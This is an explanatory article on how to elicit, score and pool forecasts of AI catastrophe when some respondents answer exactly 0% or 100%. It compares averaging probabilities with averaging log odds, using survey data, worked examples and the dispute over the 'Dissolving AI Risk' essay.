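# Probabilities of exactly zero or one in AI risk forecasts: how to elicit them, score them and pool them

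## Why a probability of exactly zero or one causes trouble

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often ask experts for probabilities, such as the probability that AI will cause human extinction or that machines will outperform people at every task by 2050. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or from 0% to 100%) that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. Researchers can't estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from past frequencies, so they collect many people's judgements and combine them into one figure, a step forecasters call pooling.

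Most answers fall between zero and one, but many are exactly zero or one. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), machine learning researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst option was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for it was 5% and the average was 14%. It received at least 10% from 48% of respondents and 0% from a quarter. In the larger 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so about a third gave zero to at least one of them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, also produced a few zeros, even though its 169 participants included "superforecasters", people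 with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

An analyst who must publish one number from such a set of answers has to choose how to summarize them, even if none of them is zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to a 2023 question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, so the published number can triple depending on which summary the analyst chooses. A widely used way of pooling, which averages "log odds" instead of probabilities, would turn the 2022 answers into a combined risk of exactly 0%, whatever the three quarters of respondents who didn't answer 0% thought. If even one of them had answered 100%, the method would have produced no number.

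### Odds, log odds and calibration

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
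| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| One in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 |
| 0% | 0 | minus infinity |

Dividing a small probability by ten lowers its log odds by about 2.3, and repeating this never brings the probability to zero. The log odds scale is symmetric around 50%, with 99.9% at +6.91 and 100% at plus infinity.

The two scales differ most for small probabilities. One in a million and 0.1% are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart, but their log odds differ by 6.91, as much as the log odds of 0.1% and 50%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe often fall in this range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts on the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, which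 would look like zero on an ordinary bar chart, and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid.

Even people known for extreme views tend to avoid probabilities of exactly zero or one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the danger that range from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both have finite log odds, roughly −9.2 or lower and +6.9, so an analyst can average them with the log odds of other people's answers. This doesn't work for 0% and 100%, because their log odds are infinite.

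A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given 10% happen about one time in ten. Forecasts of 0% are calibrated only if none of those events ever happens. However, a track record rarely reveals that a forecaster has given 0% to events that could happen. Even with 1,000 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 0.1%, the chance that none occurs is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A forecaster who called all 1,000 impossible would have a better than one in three chance of a record with no errors. If the event were human extinction, nobody would be left to mark the forecast wrong.

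### Why evidence cannot move a zero

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't. A positive result turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into posterior odds of 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Three more positive results from independent tests of the same quality would raise the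 odds to 10,000 to 999 and the probability to 91%, so four results would be enough to reverse the patient's initial opinion that the disease was very unlikely.

If the patient starts at a probability of exactly zero, the odds are also zero, and multiplying them by ten or ten thousand leaves them at zero. In log odds, each test adds about 2.3, but the starting value is minus infinity, and adding a finite number to it doesn't change it. A probability of one causes the same problem because it implies a probability of zero that the event won't happen.

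Pruss (2021) derives the point without odds. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is P(H and E)/P(E). The numerator can be no larger than P(H), so if P(H) is zero and P(E) is positive, the fraction is zero. If P(E) is zero, the fraction is 0/0 and the formula gives no answer. The philosopher John Earman discusses this case in *Believing the Unbelievable*, where he calls the standard rules "hamstrung" by events of zero probability and finds the proposed repairs inadequate.

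A respondent who sincerely put 0% on extinction from AI and followed Bayes' rule would thus stay at 0% after any accident or warning sign to which they had given a nonzero probability. Many people who enter zero in a survey may not hold so rigid a view.

### Cromwell's rule and the dispute over it

The statistician Dennis Lindley based a rule on this arithmetic, which he called Cromwell's rule. It reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone makes false or true, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and leaves some doubt about everything else. The name comes from a letter of August 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's own example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He thought a probability of one in a million was enough for it, but a person who gave it a probability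 of zero could not raise that probability even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

Philosophers call a close relative of the rule "regularity". *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) defines it as the principle that a rational person gives a positive probability to every proposition that is true in at least one possible world. Whether this forbids a zero in an AI forecast depends on which worlds count, which the definition leaves open. Extinction caused by AI before 2030 is logically possible, but a respondent might hold that it contradicts something else we know, for instance about engineering, and defend a zero on that ground.

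Besides the argument from evidence, supporters of regularity have an argument from betting. Someone who gives an event probability zero should see no cost in promising, for free, to pay $1,000 if it happens. That person can lose from the promise and cannot gain from it. Abner Shimony argued in 1955 that a rational person's probabilities should never recommend such a deal. (Extinction is an awkward event to bet on, since nobody could collect.)

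Objections to regularity, the view that anything possible must have a probability above zero, come mostly from infinite cases. Suppose a perfectly fair spinner can stop at any of infinitely many points. If each point had the same positive probability, however tiny, the total for some finite number of points would be above one. At one in a million each, a million and one points would be enough. Each point must therefore have probability zero, yet the spinner stops at one of them, so on this view an event with probability zero can still be possible. Hajek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, reviews and rejects the defences of regularity and concludes that rationality does not require it. Some defenders have turned to the hyperreals, a number system that includes positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, so that each point can have a probability above zero. Easwaran, in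 *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that this response rests on two mistakes. The debate continues, and Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that four claims in this area cannot all be true, although philosophers have defended versions of three of them and the fourth is at least plausible.

None of this does much to justify a zero on an AI survey. Some of the spinner's outcomes must have probability zero because there are infinitely many of them and their probabilities can't total more than one. "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" has only two outcomes, and both can have a positive probability. One can accept everything Hajek says about regularity and still think that a respondent who answers 0% to that question should give a reason.

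### Two ways to pool, and a panel of five

Suppose that n respondents give probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the same event, and that the analyst trusts them equally. Linear pooling is the ordinary average:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Log-odds pooling averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/n, where Lᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

Averaging logarithms is the same as taking a geometric mean, so the pooled odds are the n-th root of the product of everyone's odds. A third way of writing the rule is the most useful one for extreme answers:

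P = A/(A + B), where A = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) and B = ((1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ))^(1/n)

With moderate forecasts, the choice between linear and log-odds pooling makes little difference. Neyman imagines a meteorologist whose three weather models put the chance that a hurricane hits Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the log-odds pool is about 31%. Adding a fourth model that gives 0% lowers the linear pool to 26% and the log-odds pool to zero.

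The methods give different results because they suit different assumptions about what the respondents know. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging probabilities is correct when one of several alternative cases applies and each number is the probability within its own case. With equal weights, this assumes that one of the respondents has the right model of the world and that each is equally likely to be that respondent. A zero from one of n respondents then has a weight of only 1/n. Log odds, by contrast, measure strength of evidence. Neyman explains that if everyone starts from a common prior, the log-odds pool is the opinion of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's evidence. A respondent at 0% is treated as having infinitely strong evidence against the event, which makes the average infinite.

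Definitions of the log-odds pool usually exclude probabilities of exactly zero or one. Neyman's definition covers only forecasts that give every outcome a non-zero probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026), which uses the same kind of pooling to model a neural network as a group of smaller agents, also assumes that every probability is strictly positive. An analyst cannot assume this about a finished survey in which some respondents answered zero.

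In an invented panel, five respondents put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their linear pool is 61.1/5, or 12.2%, and their median is 1%. Their log-odds pool, with the zero left in, is 0%, because the zero makes the product A equal to zero while B stays positive. The result would still be 0% if the other four all changed their answers to 99%, or if the panel had a thousand respondents and only one answered zero.

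A single answer of 100% has the opposite effect. If the respondent who said 0% says 100% instead, B is zero and A is positive, so the log-odds pool is 100%, even though three of the five respondents put the risk at 10% or less.

| The five answers | Linear pool | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 100% | 32.2% | 10% | 100% |
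| 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 100% | 22.2% | 1% | no value |

In the last row the panel contains both a zero and a one, so A and B are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Some programs return 50% here, but Tammet and colleagues point out, for the case of two sources, that this is a convention and does not follow from the rule.

No single figure is the right pool of a 0% and a 100%, because the two answers don't show how close to certain each respondent was. The conventional 50% matches the log-odds pool only if the respondents were equally far from the two ends, at 0.1% and 99.9% for example. If they meant 0.1% and 99.9999%, the pool would be 97%, and if they meant one in a million and 99.9%, it would be 3%. An analyst could get any figure between 0% and 100% by choosing suitable near-certainties to replace the zero and the one.

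Forecasters and statisticians have argued for five ways of dealing with such answers:

- average the probabilities as they stand, so that a zero counts as one vote among many;
- replace each zero or one with a number slightly inside the range, and then average the log odds;
- adjust the pooled forecast afterwards, sharpening it by moving it away from 50% or softening it by moving it back;
- limit the influence of extreme answers, by taking the median or trimming both ends, or leave those answers out;
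- discourage false certainty when people give their forecasts, with a scoring rule such as the logarithmic score, under which a zero for something that then happens earns an infinite penalty.

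## The case for averaging probabilities and counting a zero as one vote

The main argument for linear pooling takes one line of probability theory. Suppose that exactly one of n respondents has the right model of how AI will develop, and the analyst doesn't know which one. Let Z = i stand for the case in which respondent i is that person, let wᵢ be the probability of that case, and let pᵢ be the probability of extinction if respondent i is right. The cases exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the law of total probability gives

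P(extinction) = P(Z = 1) × P(extinction | Z = 1) + … + P(Z = n) × P(extinction | Z = n) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the vertical bar means "given that". If the analyst has no reason to favour anyone, every weight is 1/n and the sum is the ordinary average. A zero needs no special handling, since it simply adds nothing to the sum. An analyst who suspects that the people answering zero were careless can give them less weight and everyone else more.

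Tammet and colleagues illustrate the assumption with an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". A claim has a 30% chance of being true if the question concerns the English city and 80% if it concerns the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim's overall chance of being true is 55%. The two numbers describe different cities, so neither should strengthen or weaken the other.

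The derivation also requires that the analyst can't tell from the answers who is right. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen describes a case where one expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing useful, and the analyst can't identify the good expert even after seeing the numbers. Few survey panels are like that. But AI forecasters disagree about basic assumptions, such as whether an AI system could acquire the means to overpower people, and to that extent their answers are more like the two readings of "Cambridge" than like several measurements of one quantity.

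Under this model, a group's forecast can respond to evidence even if one member's forecast stays at zero. Suppose one respondent puts extinction at 0% and another at 10%, with equal weights, so the pool is 5%. Then a serious accident happens, which the first respondent had thought 1% likely and the second 20% likely. Because the second respondent gave the accident 20 times the probability, Bayes' rule raises that respondent's weight from 1/2 to 20/21 and lowers the first's to 1/21. If the accident also raises the second respondent's extinction forecast to 30% while the first stays at zero, the pool becomes 28.6%. An analyst who keeps the weights equal gets only 15%.

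### Averages add up

If experts' probabilities for a set of exclusive outcomes total 100%, their averages do too, but log-odds pools may not. In an example of Mennen's, exactly one of A, B and C must happen. One expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the second 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third 25%, 25% and 50%. Averaging gives each outcome one third. Log-odds pooling, done separately for each outcome, gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. It also gives "A or B" about 67.5%, although its separate probabilities for A and B add up to about 65%.

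This matters for questions with several exclusive outcomes, like the one in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. An analyst can scale the log-odds pools up until they total 100%, as several readers suggested to Mennen. The reply was that the forecast for A would then depend on which other questions the experts had answered. It would be 32.5% if they were asked only about A, but 33.3% if they were also asked about B and C. The scaling can only raise the forecast, and an analyst who knows in advance which way a forecast will move should already have moved it.

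The flaw amounts to less than one percentage point here. It doesn't arise for a single yes/no question, because the log-odds pools for "extinction" and "no extinction" always total 100%.

### Small probabilities and large stakes

In September 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, recommended averaging log odds by default. The philosopher Toby Ord objected with an argument about decisions. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 10, and another is worth 500 with a disputed probability and nothing otherwise. Two experts put that probability at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%, so the gamble has an expected value of 25.25 and is the better choice. Averaging the log odds gives about 1%, so the gamble's expected value is about 5 and the certain 10 is better.

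If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, or one in a billion, the average hardly changes, at 5%. The log-odds pool falls to about 0.001%, and the gamble would be worth less than 10 even if the prize were a thousand times larger. With the first forecast fixed at 10%, the log-odds pool is roughly a third of the square root of the second forecast when that forecast is small. However large the prize, a low enough second forecast makes the gamble look worthless, and a forecast of exactly zero does so for every prize. Ord found this absurd, since the first expert might be right. The average can't fall below 5%, whatever the second expert says.

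Spending on protection against an AI catastrophe has the same structure, with a vast possible loss and a disputed probability. But the argument holds only if the first expert has a decent chance of being right. If the second expert has inspected the gamble and found that it can't pay out, 5% is far too high.

Ord defended averaging probabilities only in some cases. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, the average of 5.05% implies that it will last about 20 years. The experts' own figures imply 10 years and 1,000 years, so if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. The quantity that needs averaging is the one the decision depends on. The same mistake is possible when converting yearly AI risks into a risk for the century. Yearly risks of 1% and 0.001% compound over 100 years to 63.4% and 0.1%, which average 31.7%.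 Averaging the yearly risks first and then compounding gives 39.5%, which is too high because each year that passes safely is evidence for the lower figure.

In another of Ord's examples, every kind of average gives the wrong answer. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards and each report a 50% chance that the third will win. A player holding the king would have reported 0%, so the third player must have it, and the right answer is 100%. An analyst could not work this out from the two numbers without knowing how the players had arrived at them.

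Sevilla accepted that averaging probabilities is right for experts who reason from incompatible assumptions and don't allow for the chance that their own are wrong. For experts who have already weighed one another's arguments, Sevilla still preferred averaging log odds. On this view, the choice depends on whether a respondent's 0% means "zero if my view of AI is right" or "zero, all things considered". Averaging probabilities suits the first meaning. The second would be an extraordinary claim, and averaging would ignore most of the information in it.

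### How far one respondent can move an average

Suppose n − 1 respondents have an average of m, and one more respondent answers p. The new average is

M = ((n − 1) × m + p)/n

Suppose a panel has n forecasters, one of whom gives a probability of p while the others average m. Including p changes the average by (p − m)/n. A zero therefore lowers the average by m/n, to m × (n − 1)/n, which is a reduction of a fifth in a panel of five and a thousandth in a panel of a thousand. A one raises the average by (1 − m)/n, to at least 1/n even if everybody else said zero. When the others average 1%, a one moves the average 99 times as far as a zero does.

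In the five-person panel, the 0% lowers the average from 15.3% to 12.2%, whereas a 100% in its place would raise it to 32.2%. The 50% answer contributes 10 of the 12.2 points. Zeros also have a limited effect on the average in real surveys. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of the answers were zero and the average was 14%, so the other answers must have averaged about 19%, and the zeros lowered the average by about five points.

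Mennen counts this resistance as an advantage. Because probabilities stop at 0 and 1, one unreliable respondent cannot move the average of a large group by much, whereas one careless answer can move an average of log odds by any amount. This is true in percentage points, but one person can still change the average a lot relative to a small risk. If 999 people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% and one prankster answers 100%, the average more than doubles, to 0.18%.

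Sevilla made a similar objection in October 2023, in the comments on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). Sevilla argued that averaging defers too much to people who give high probabilities, because if one dissenter among ten experts says 50%, the average is at least 5%, whatever the other nine know. Sevilla also thought an analyst could safely assume that anyone who answers zero isn't taking the question seriously, and ignore them.

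A defender of averaging can accept the arithmetic and reply that the average should have this floor. If each of the ten has a one in ten chance of holding the right model, the dissenter's view does contribute five percentage points of risk. The reply fails if the analyst knows that the dissenter is wrong. One of Mennen's readers gave the example of ten people who estimate the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the log-odds pool is about one in 20 million.

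Another reader supplied a case with the same ten numbers that supports the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus whose genome contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Even the average of 1% is much too low. Background knowledge about lotteries and viruses lets us tell the two cases apart, but we have much less of it about human extinction from AI.

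Critics of averaging also complain that it discards information. Averaging a 10% forecast with 0.1% gives almost the same result as averaging it with one in a billion, although the lower forecast seems to imply much stronger evidence. Mennen replies that an extreme number need not reflect strong evidence. For example, two experts might forecast a particular sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives it a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the figure for a fair coin, and the other says 10%. The second expert is claiming much stronger evidence, because evidence moves a forecast away from its starting point, which here is about one in a million. Forecasters don't agree on a starting point for AI extinction, so it isn't obvious whether 0.01% or 50% would need stronger evidence.

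### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* led to a public argument about which pooling rule to use. According to Schukraft, the essay won one of two third prizes of $25,000 in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It estimated a 1.6% probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe if human-level AI is invented. Critics said the same data supported about 9.7%.

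Bates adapted a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which a catastrophe happens only if six steps occur in turn. The steps include strong incentives to build the AI systems, the difficulty of aligning them with human intentions, and their growing powerful enough to disempower nearly everyone. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing a respondent at random for each step and multiplying the six answers together. The 1.6% is the log-odds pool of these forecasts, and 9.7% is their ordinary average.

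The pooling method and the random drawing of steps each affect the result, as an invented example shows. One respondent gives 10% to each of two steps, and another gives 90% to each. Their own totals are 1% and 81%. The linear pool of these totals is 41%, and the log-odds pool is 17%. Drawing each step's answer at random from the two respondents also creates two mixed forecasts of 9%, one for each way of combining a 10% with a 90%. The linear pool of all four products is 25%, and the log-odds pool is 12.5%. Random drawing lowers both figures because it combines the second respondent's high answers with the first's low ones, and a single low answer is enough to make a product low.

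A critic of the essay suggested comparing the artificial forecasts with the products of each respondent's own six answers, and the author worked out the figures:

| Answers multiplied together | Log-odds pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Six random draws from all respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own six answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but changing the pooling rule multiplies the result by six or more, while keeping each person's answers together multiplies it by less than two. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, Sevilla said the core problem was assuming that the steps are independent, and that using log odds mattered less. In these data, the pooling rule made much more difference than the independence assumption.

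The number of questions mattered at least as much. Bates also asked respondents directly for the overall probability, and the log-odds pool of their direct answers was 23.2%. Multiplying their own answers to the six steps and pooling the results by the same rule gave 2.3%, a tenth as much. Bates regarded the answers as consistent because pooling each step first and then multiplying the six pooled figures gave 18.7%, which is close to 23.2%. But pooling first lets one person's near-certainty about a step offset another person's doubt. This can't happen if the answers are multiplied before pooling, since a forecast with 1% at one step can't exceed 1% overall. The order matters less when probabilities are averaged. The product of the six average answers was also about 9.7%, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages when the steps come from independent draws.

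Zeros and ones would have made the log-odds calculation impossible, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, reasoning that such answers must be shorthand for near-certainty. Other answers were left alone, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% ended up more certain than one who wrote 100%, which Bates acknowledged was odd. Ted Sanders, another entrant in the contest, worried in the comments on Schukraft that a single answer of 0% would bring the whole model down to zero. The replacement prevented that, but it made the 1.6% depend partly on the choice of 1%. Replacing zeros with 0.01% would have lowered the log-odds figure further and left the average almost unchanged. Low answers greatly reduced the log-odds figure in any case. Removing the most extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, raised it to about 7%.

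The essay's own results provide the best argument against 1.6% as an overall probability. Bates presented the artificial forecasts as worlds we might be living in, with a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk is above 35%. By the law of total probability, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Schukraft's announcement, concluded that the headline figure should have been the average, 9.7%. Bates answered that the spread of risks mattered more than any single figure, and claimed only a weak preference for log odds.

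If the artificial forecasts are possible worlds, the critics are right and the figure should be 9.7%. Combining them using log odds would be defensible if an analyst treated them as the opinions of 5,000 forecasters, but almost all of these forecasters are composites of several people and may hold views that nobody in the survey held.

### What averaging costs when its assumption fails

Tammet and colleagues measured how much an analyst loses by using the wrong rule. They simulated pairs of forecasts in settings where they knew the correct combined probability, and scored each rule by how much money an imaginary gambler would end up with by using it. Each round, the gambler splits all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled forecast, and the winning stake is doubled. A loss of one bit leaves the gambler with half as much money as one who used the correct probability.

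| How the two forecasts arise | Loss from averaging, bits per round | Loss from log-odds pooling, bits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Each applies in one of two possible cases | 0 | 0.002 |
| Each rests on separate, independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| As above, but both forecasters report log odds twice as large as they should be | 0.015 | 0 |

With independent evidence, the gambler who averages has about 54% as much money after ten rounds as the gambler who knows the right probabilities, and 1/478 as much after 100 rounds. If two forecasters start from 50% and separate evidence takes each of them to 80%, the correct combined figure is 94%. Averaging and log-odds pooling both give 80%, which is why gamblers who use them lose money. Mennen concedes that averaging is wrong in such cases. Multiplying the odds, with an allowance for the shared starting point, corrects this and can produce a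 forecast more extreme than any of the individual ones. For the same reason, averages of well-calibrated forecasts tend to be not extreme enough.

Mennen also claimed that averaging log odds is never correct. The last row of the table is a counterexample for yes/no questions, and one of Mennen's readers simulated another. In the simulation, all the experts watch the same stream of evidence, but each stops at a random moment and reports the probability at that point. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from the experts who watched longest and know most, so they should get more weight, as they do when log odds are averaged. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by a larger margin when the evidence was more volatile. Mennen first objected that these experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection.

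Neither result is much evidence about forecasts close to zero. The loss of only 0.002 bits for log-odds pooling in the first row of the table is an average over many pairs of forecasts, few of them extreme. For forecasts of 10% and one in a million, the linear pool is 5% and the log-odds pool is 0.033%. An analyst who publishes 0.033% when 5% is correct loses 0.29 bits on average, while one who publishes 5% when 0.033% is correct loses 0.07 bits. The difference between these losses grows as the lower forecast falls. If that forecast is exactly zero, an analyst who wrongly uses the log-odds pool has an infinite expected loss, while one who wrongly uses the linear pool loses 0.074 bits.

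## The case for averaging log odds after replacing zeros and ones

Neyman explained that if all forecasters start from the same opinion, averaging their log odds gives a result that reflects evidence of average strength.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same opinion about the bias. One tosses the coin 100 times and sees 70 heads, and the other tosses it another 100 times and sees 30. If they take the geometric mean of their probabilities for each possible bias and rescale the results to total 100%, which is log-odds pooling for more than two outcomes, they get exactly the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100 tosses. A person who had seen all 200 tosses would have the same best guess but more confidence in it. Ordinary averaging does much worse, producing two peaks near 30% and 70%, although the 200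 tosses together make both values very unlikely.

Adding the evidence instead of averaging it would recover the full strength of the 200 tosses, but only if the two people pool once. Suppose they each toss once and pool, then toss and pool again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails twice. If they add, the second round counts the first two tosses again, and they end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. AI forecasters have often read the same papers and heard one another's arguments, so adding their log odds would count the same evidence many times. However, Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, points out that using weights that total one, as in an average, amounts to assuming that the sources overlap as much as possible. The result is therefore too cautious when they overlap little.

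Log-odds pooling also responds to differences between small probabilities, which barely change an ordinary average. Sevilla illustrated this with an insider whose forecast is far lower than an outsider's. Mennen objected that the example is unfair, because an analyst who knows that one person is an insider should give that person more weight under any pooling rule.

Neyman's argument for averaging log odds uses the logarithmic score, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and an analyst copies one of them at random. The expected penalty is 1.50 if the event happens and 0.40 if it doesn't. Averaging the experts' log odds gives 25%, which has penalties of 1.39 and 0.29. These are lower by 0.11 in both cases, and no other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between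 the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), the ordinary average, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between 1% and 0.01%, while the logarithmic score does so sharply, so an analyst who cares about that difference has a reason to average log odds.

However, the argument from evidence depends on what the numbers describe. Suppose two people begin by thinking every bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees 98 different tosses. One sees 9 heads and the other 49, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 10% and 50%. Someone who had seen all 196 tosses would say 29.8%. The average of the two forecasts, 30%, is very close to that, while the log-odds pool, 25%, is too low. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove more generally that, for samples of equal size and a wide family of starting opinions, geometrically pooling the two people's probabilities for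 the possible biases gives the same forecast for the next toss as averaging their forecasts. Many AI forecasters also reach their figure by weighing several hypotheses about how dangerous AI is. Pooling the log odds of their final answers is not the same as pooling their opinions about those hypotheses.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

The best-known formal argument for log-odds pooling is that it is "externally Bayesian", a property that Albert Madansky introduced in 1964. Suppose the members of a group learn something and all agree on how strongly it favours one outcome over another. They can update their own opinions and then pool them, or pool their opinions and then update the result. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same answer.

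The proof for a yes/no question is short. Let o₁, o₂, … oₙ be the respondents' odds, and let K be the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, on which everyone agrees. Updating multiplies each person's odds by K. Pooling the updated odds gives

(Ko₁ × Ko₂ × … × Koₙ)^(1/n) = (Kⁿ)^(1/n) × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = K × (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the right-hand side is the original pool, updated once.

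For example, two people forecast 10% and 50%, then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they update first, their forecasts rise to 25% and 75%, and averaging the log odds gives 50%. If they pool first, averaging the log odds gives 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the evidence raises this to even odds, which is again 50%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 50% if they update first and 56% if they pool first.

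A defender of averaging can remove this discrepancy by letting the weights change. Suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance otherwise. The first person then gave the evidence a probability of 24% and the second gave it 40%, so by Bayes' rule their weights move from a half each to 3/8 and 5/8. With these weights, the average of 25% and 75% is 56%, the same as averaging first and then updating. Mennen thinks weights should change in this way, because an expert who gave the evidence a higher probability deserves more credit, and he considers external Bayesianity a fault in a rule that keeps all weights equal. Log-odds pooling doesn't require the analyst to know who expected what, but it also never shifts weight towards the better forecasters.

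Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that log-odds pooling is nearly the only method with this property. If the group's probability for an outcome depends, apart from the final rescaling, only on the members' probabilities for that outcome, then under certain regularity conditions the only externally Bayesian rules are weighted geometric means with nonnegative weights that sum to one. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) extended the result to externally Bayesian rules in general in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

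In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show how a group that averages probabilities with fixed weights can lose money for certain. A company's board has two equal camps. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3, and the other reverses these figures. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the bet is worth about $20,600 and the board takes it. The anvil factory then fails, and the broker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. The board's average probability for that is 1/2, so the bet is worth $18,500 and the board takes it as well. The board has now paid $38,000 for two bets, exactly one of which will pay $37,000, so it is certain to lose $1,000.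 If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet on the balloon factory's success, with the same result.

Pooling geometrically over the four combinations of success and failure gives each a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, so the board refuses the first bet even though every member favours it. An averaging board could also have avoided the problem by changing its weights. After the anvil factory failed, the camp that was pessimistic about anvils would have had a weight of 2/3, and the board would have valued the second bet at only about $16,400. Russell and colleagues themselves say that averaging people's starting opinions and then updating the average works better than averaging their current opinions.

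They also prove general results about rules that meet one basic requirement: when every member of a group learns the same fact, the group's opinion should change as a single Bayesian's would. No rule can meet this requirement and also make the group's probability for each claim depend only on the members' probabilities for that claim, unless one member dictates the result. For two people, any rule that meets the requirement and treats them equally must sometimes produce a probability different from the one they agree on, as with the first bet. Weighted geometric means are the only rules that meet the requirement, change continuously with the members' opinions and treat all possibilities alike. If the rule must also treat the members alike and keep their shared opinions when they agree on everything, each of the n members must have a weight of 1/n.

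The theorems assume at least three possible outcomes. They are less relevant to a single yes/no question, because the median is also externally Bayesian there. In the five-person panel with answers of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the median is 1%. If new evidence triples everyone's odds, the same person stays in the middle, now at 2.9%, and updating the 1% directly gives the same result. So external Bayesianity alone is not a reason to average the log odds of extinction instead of taking the median.

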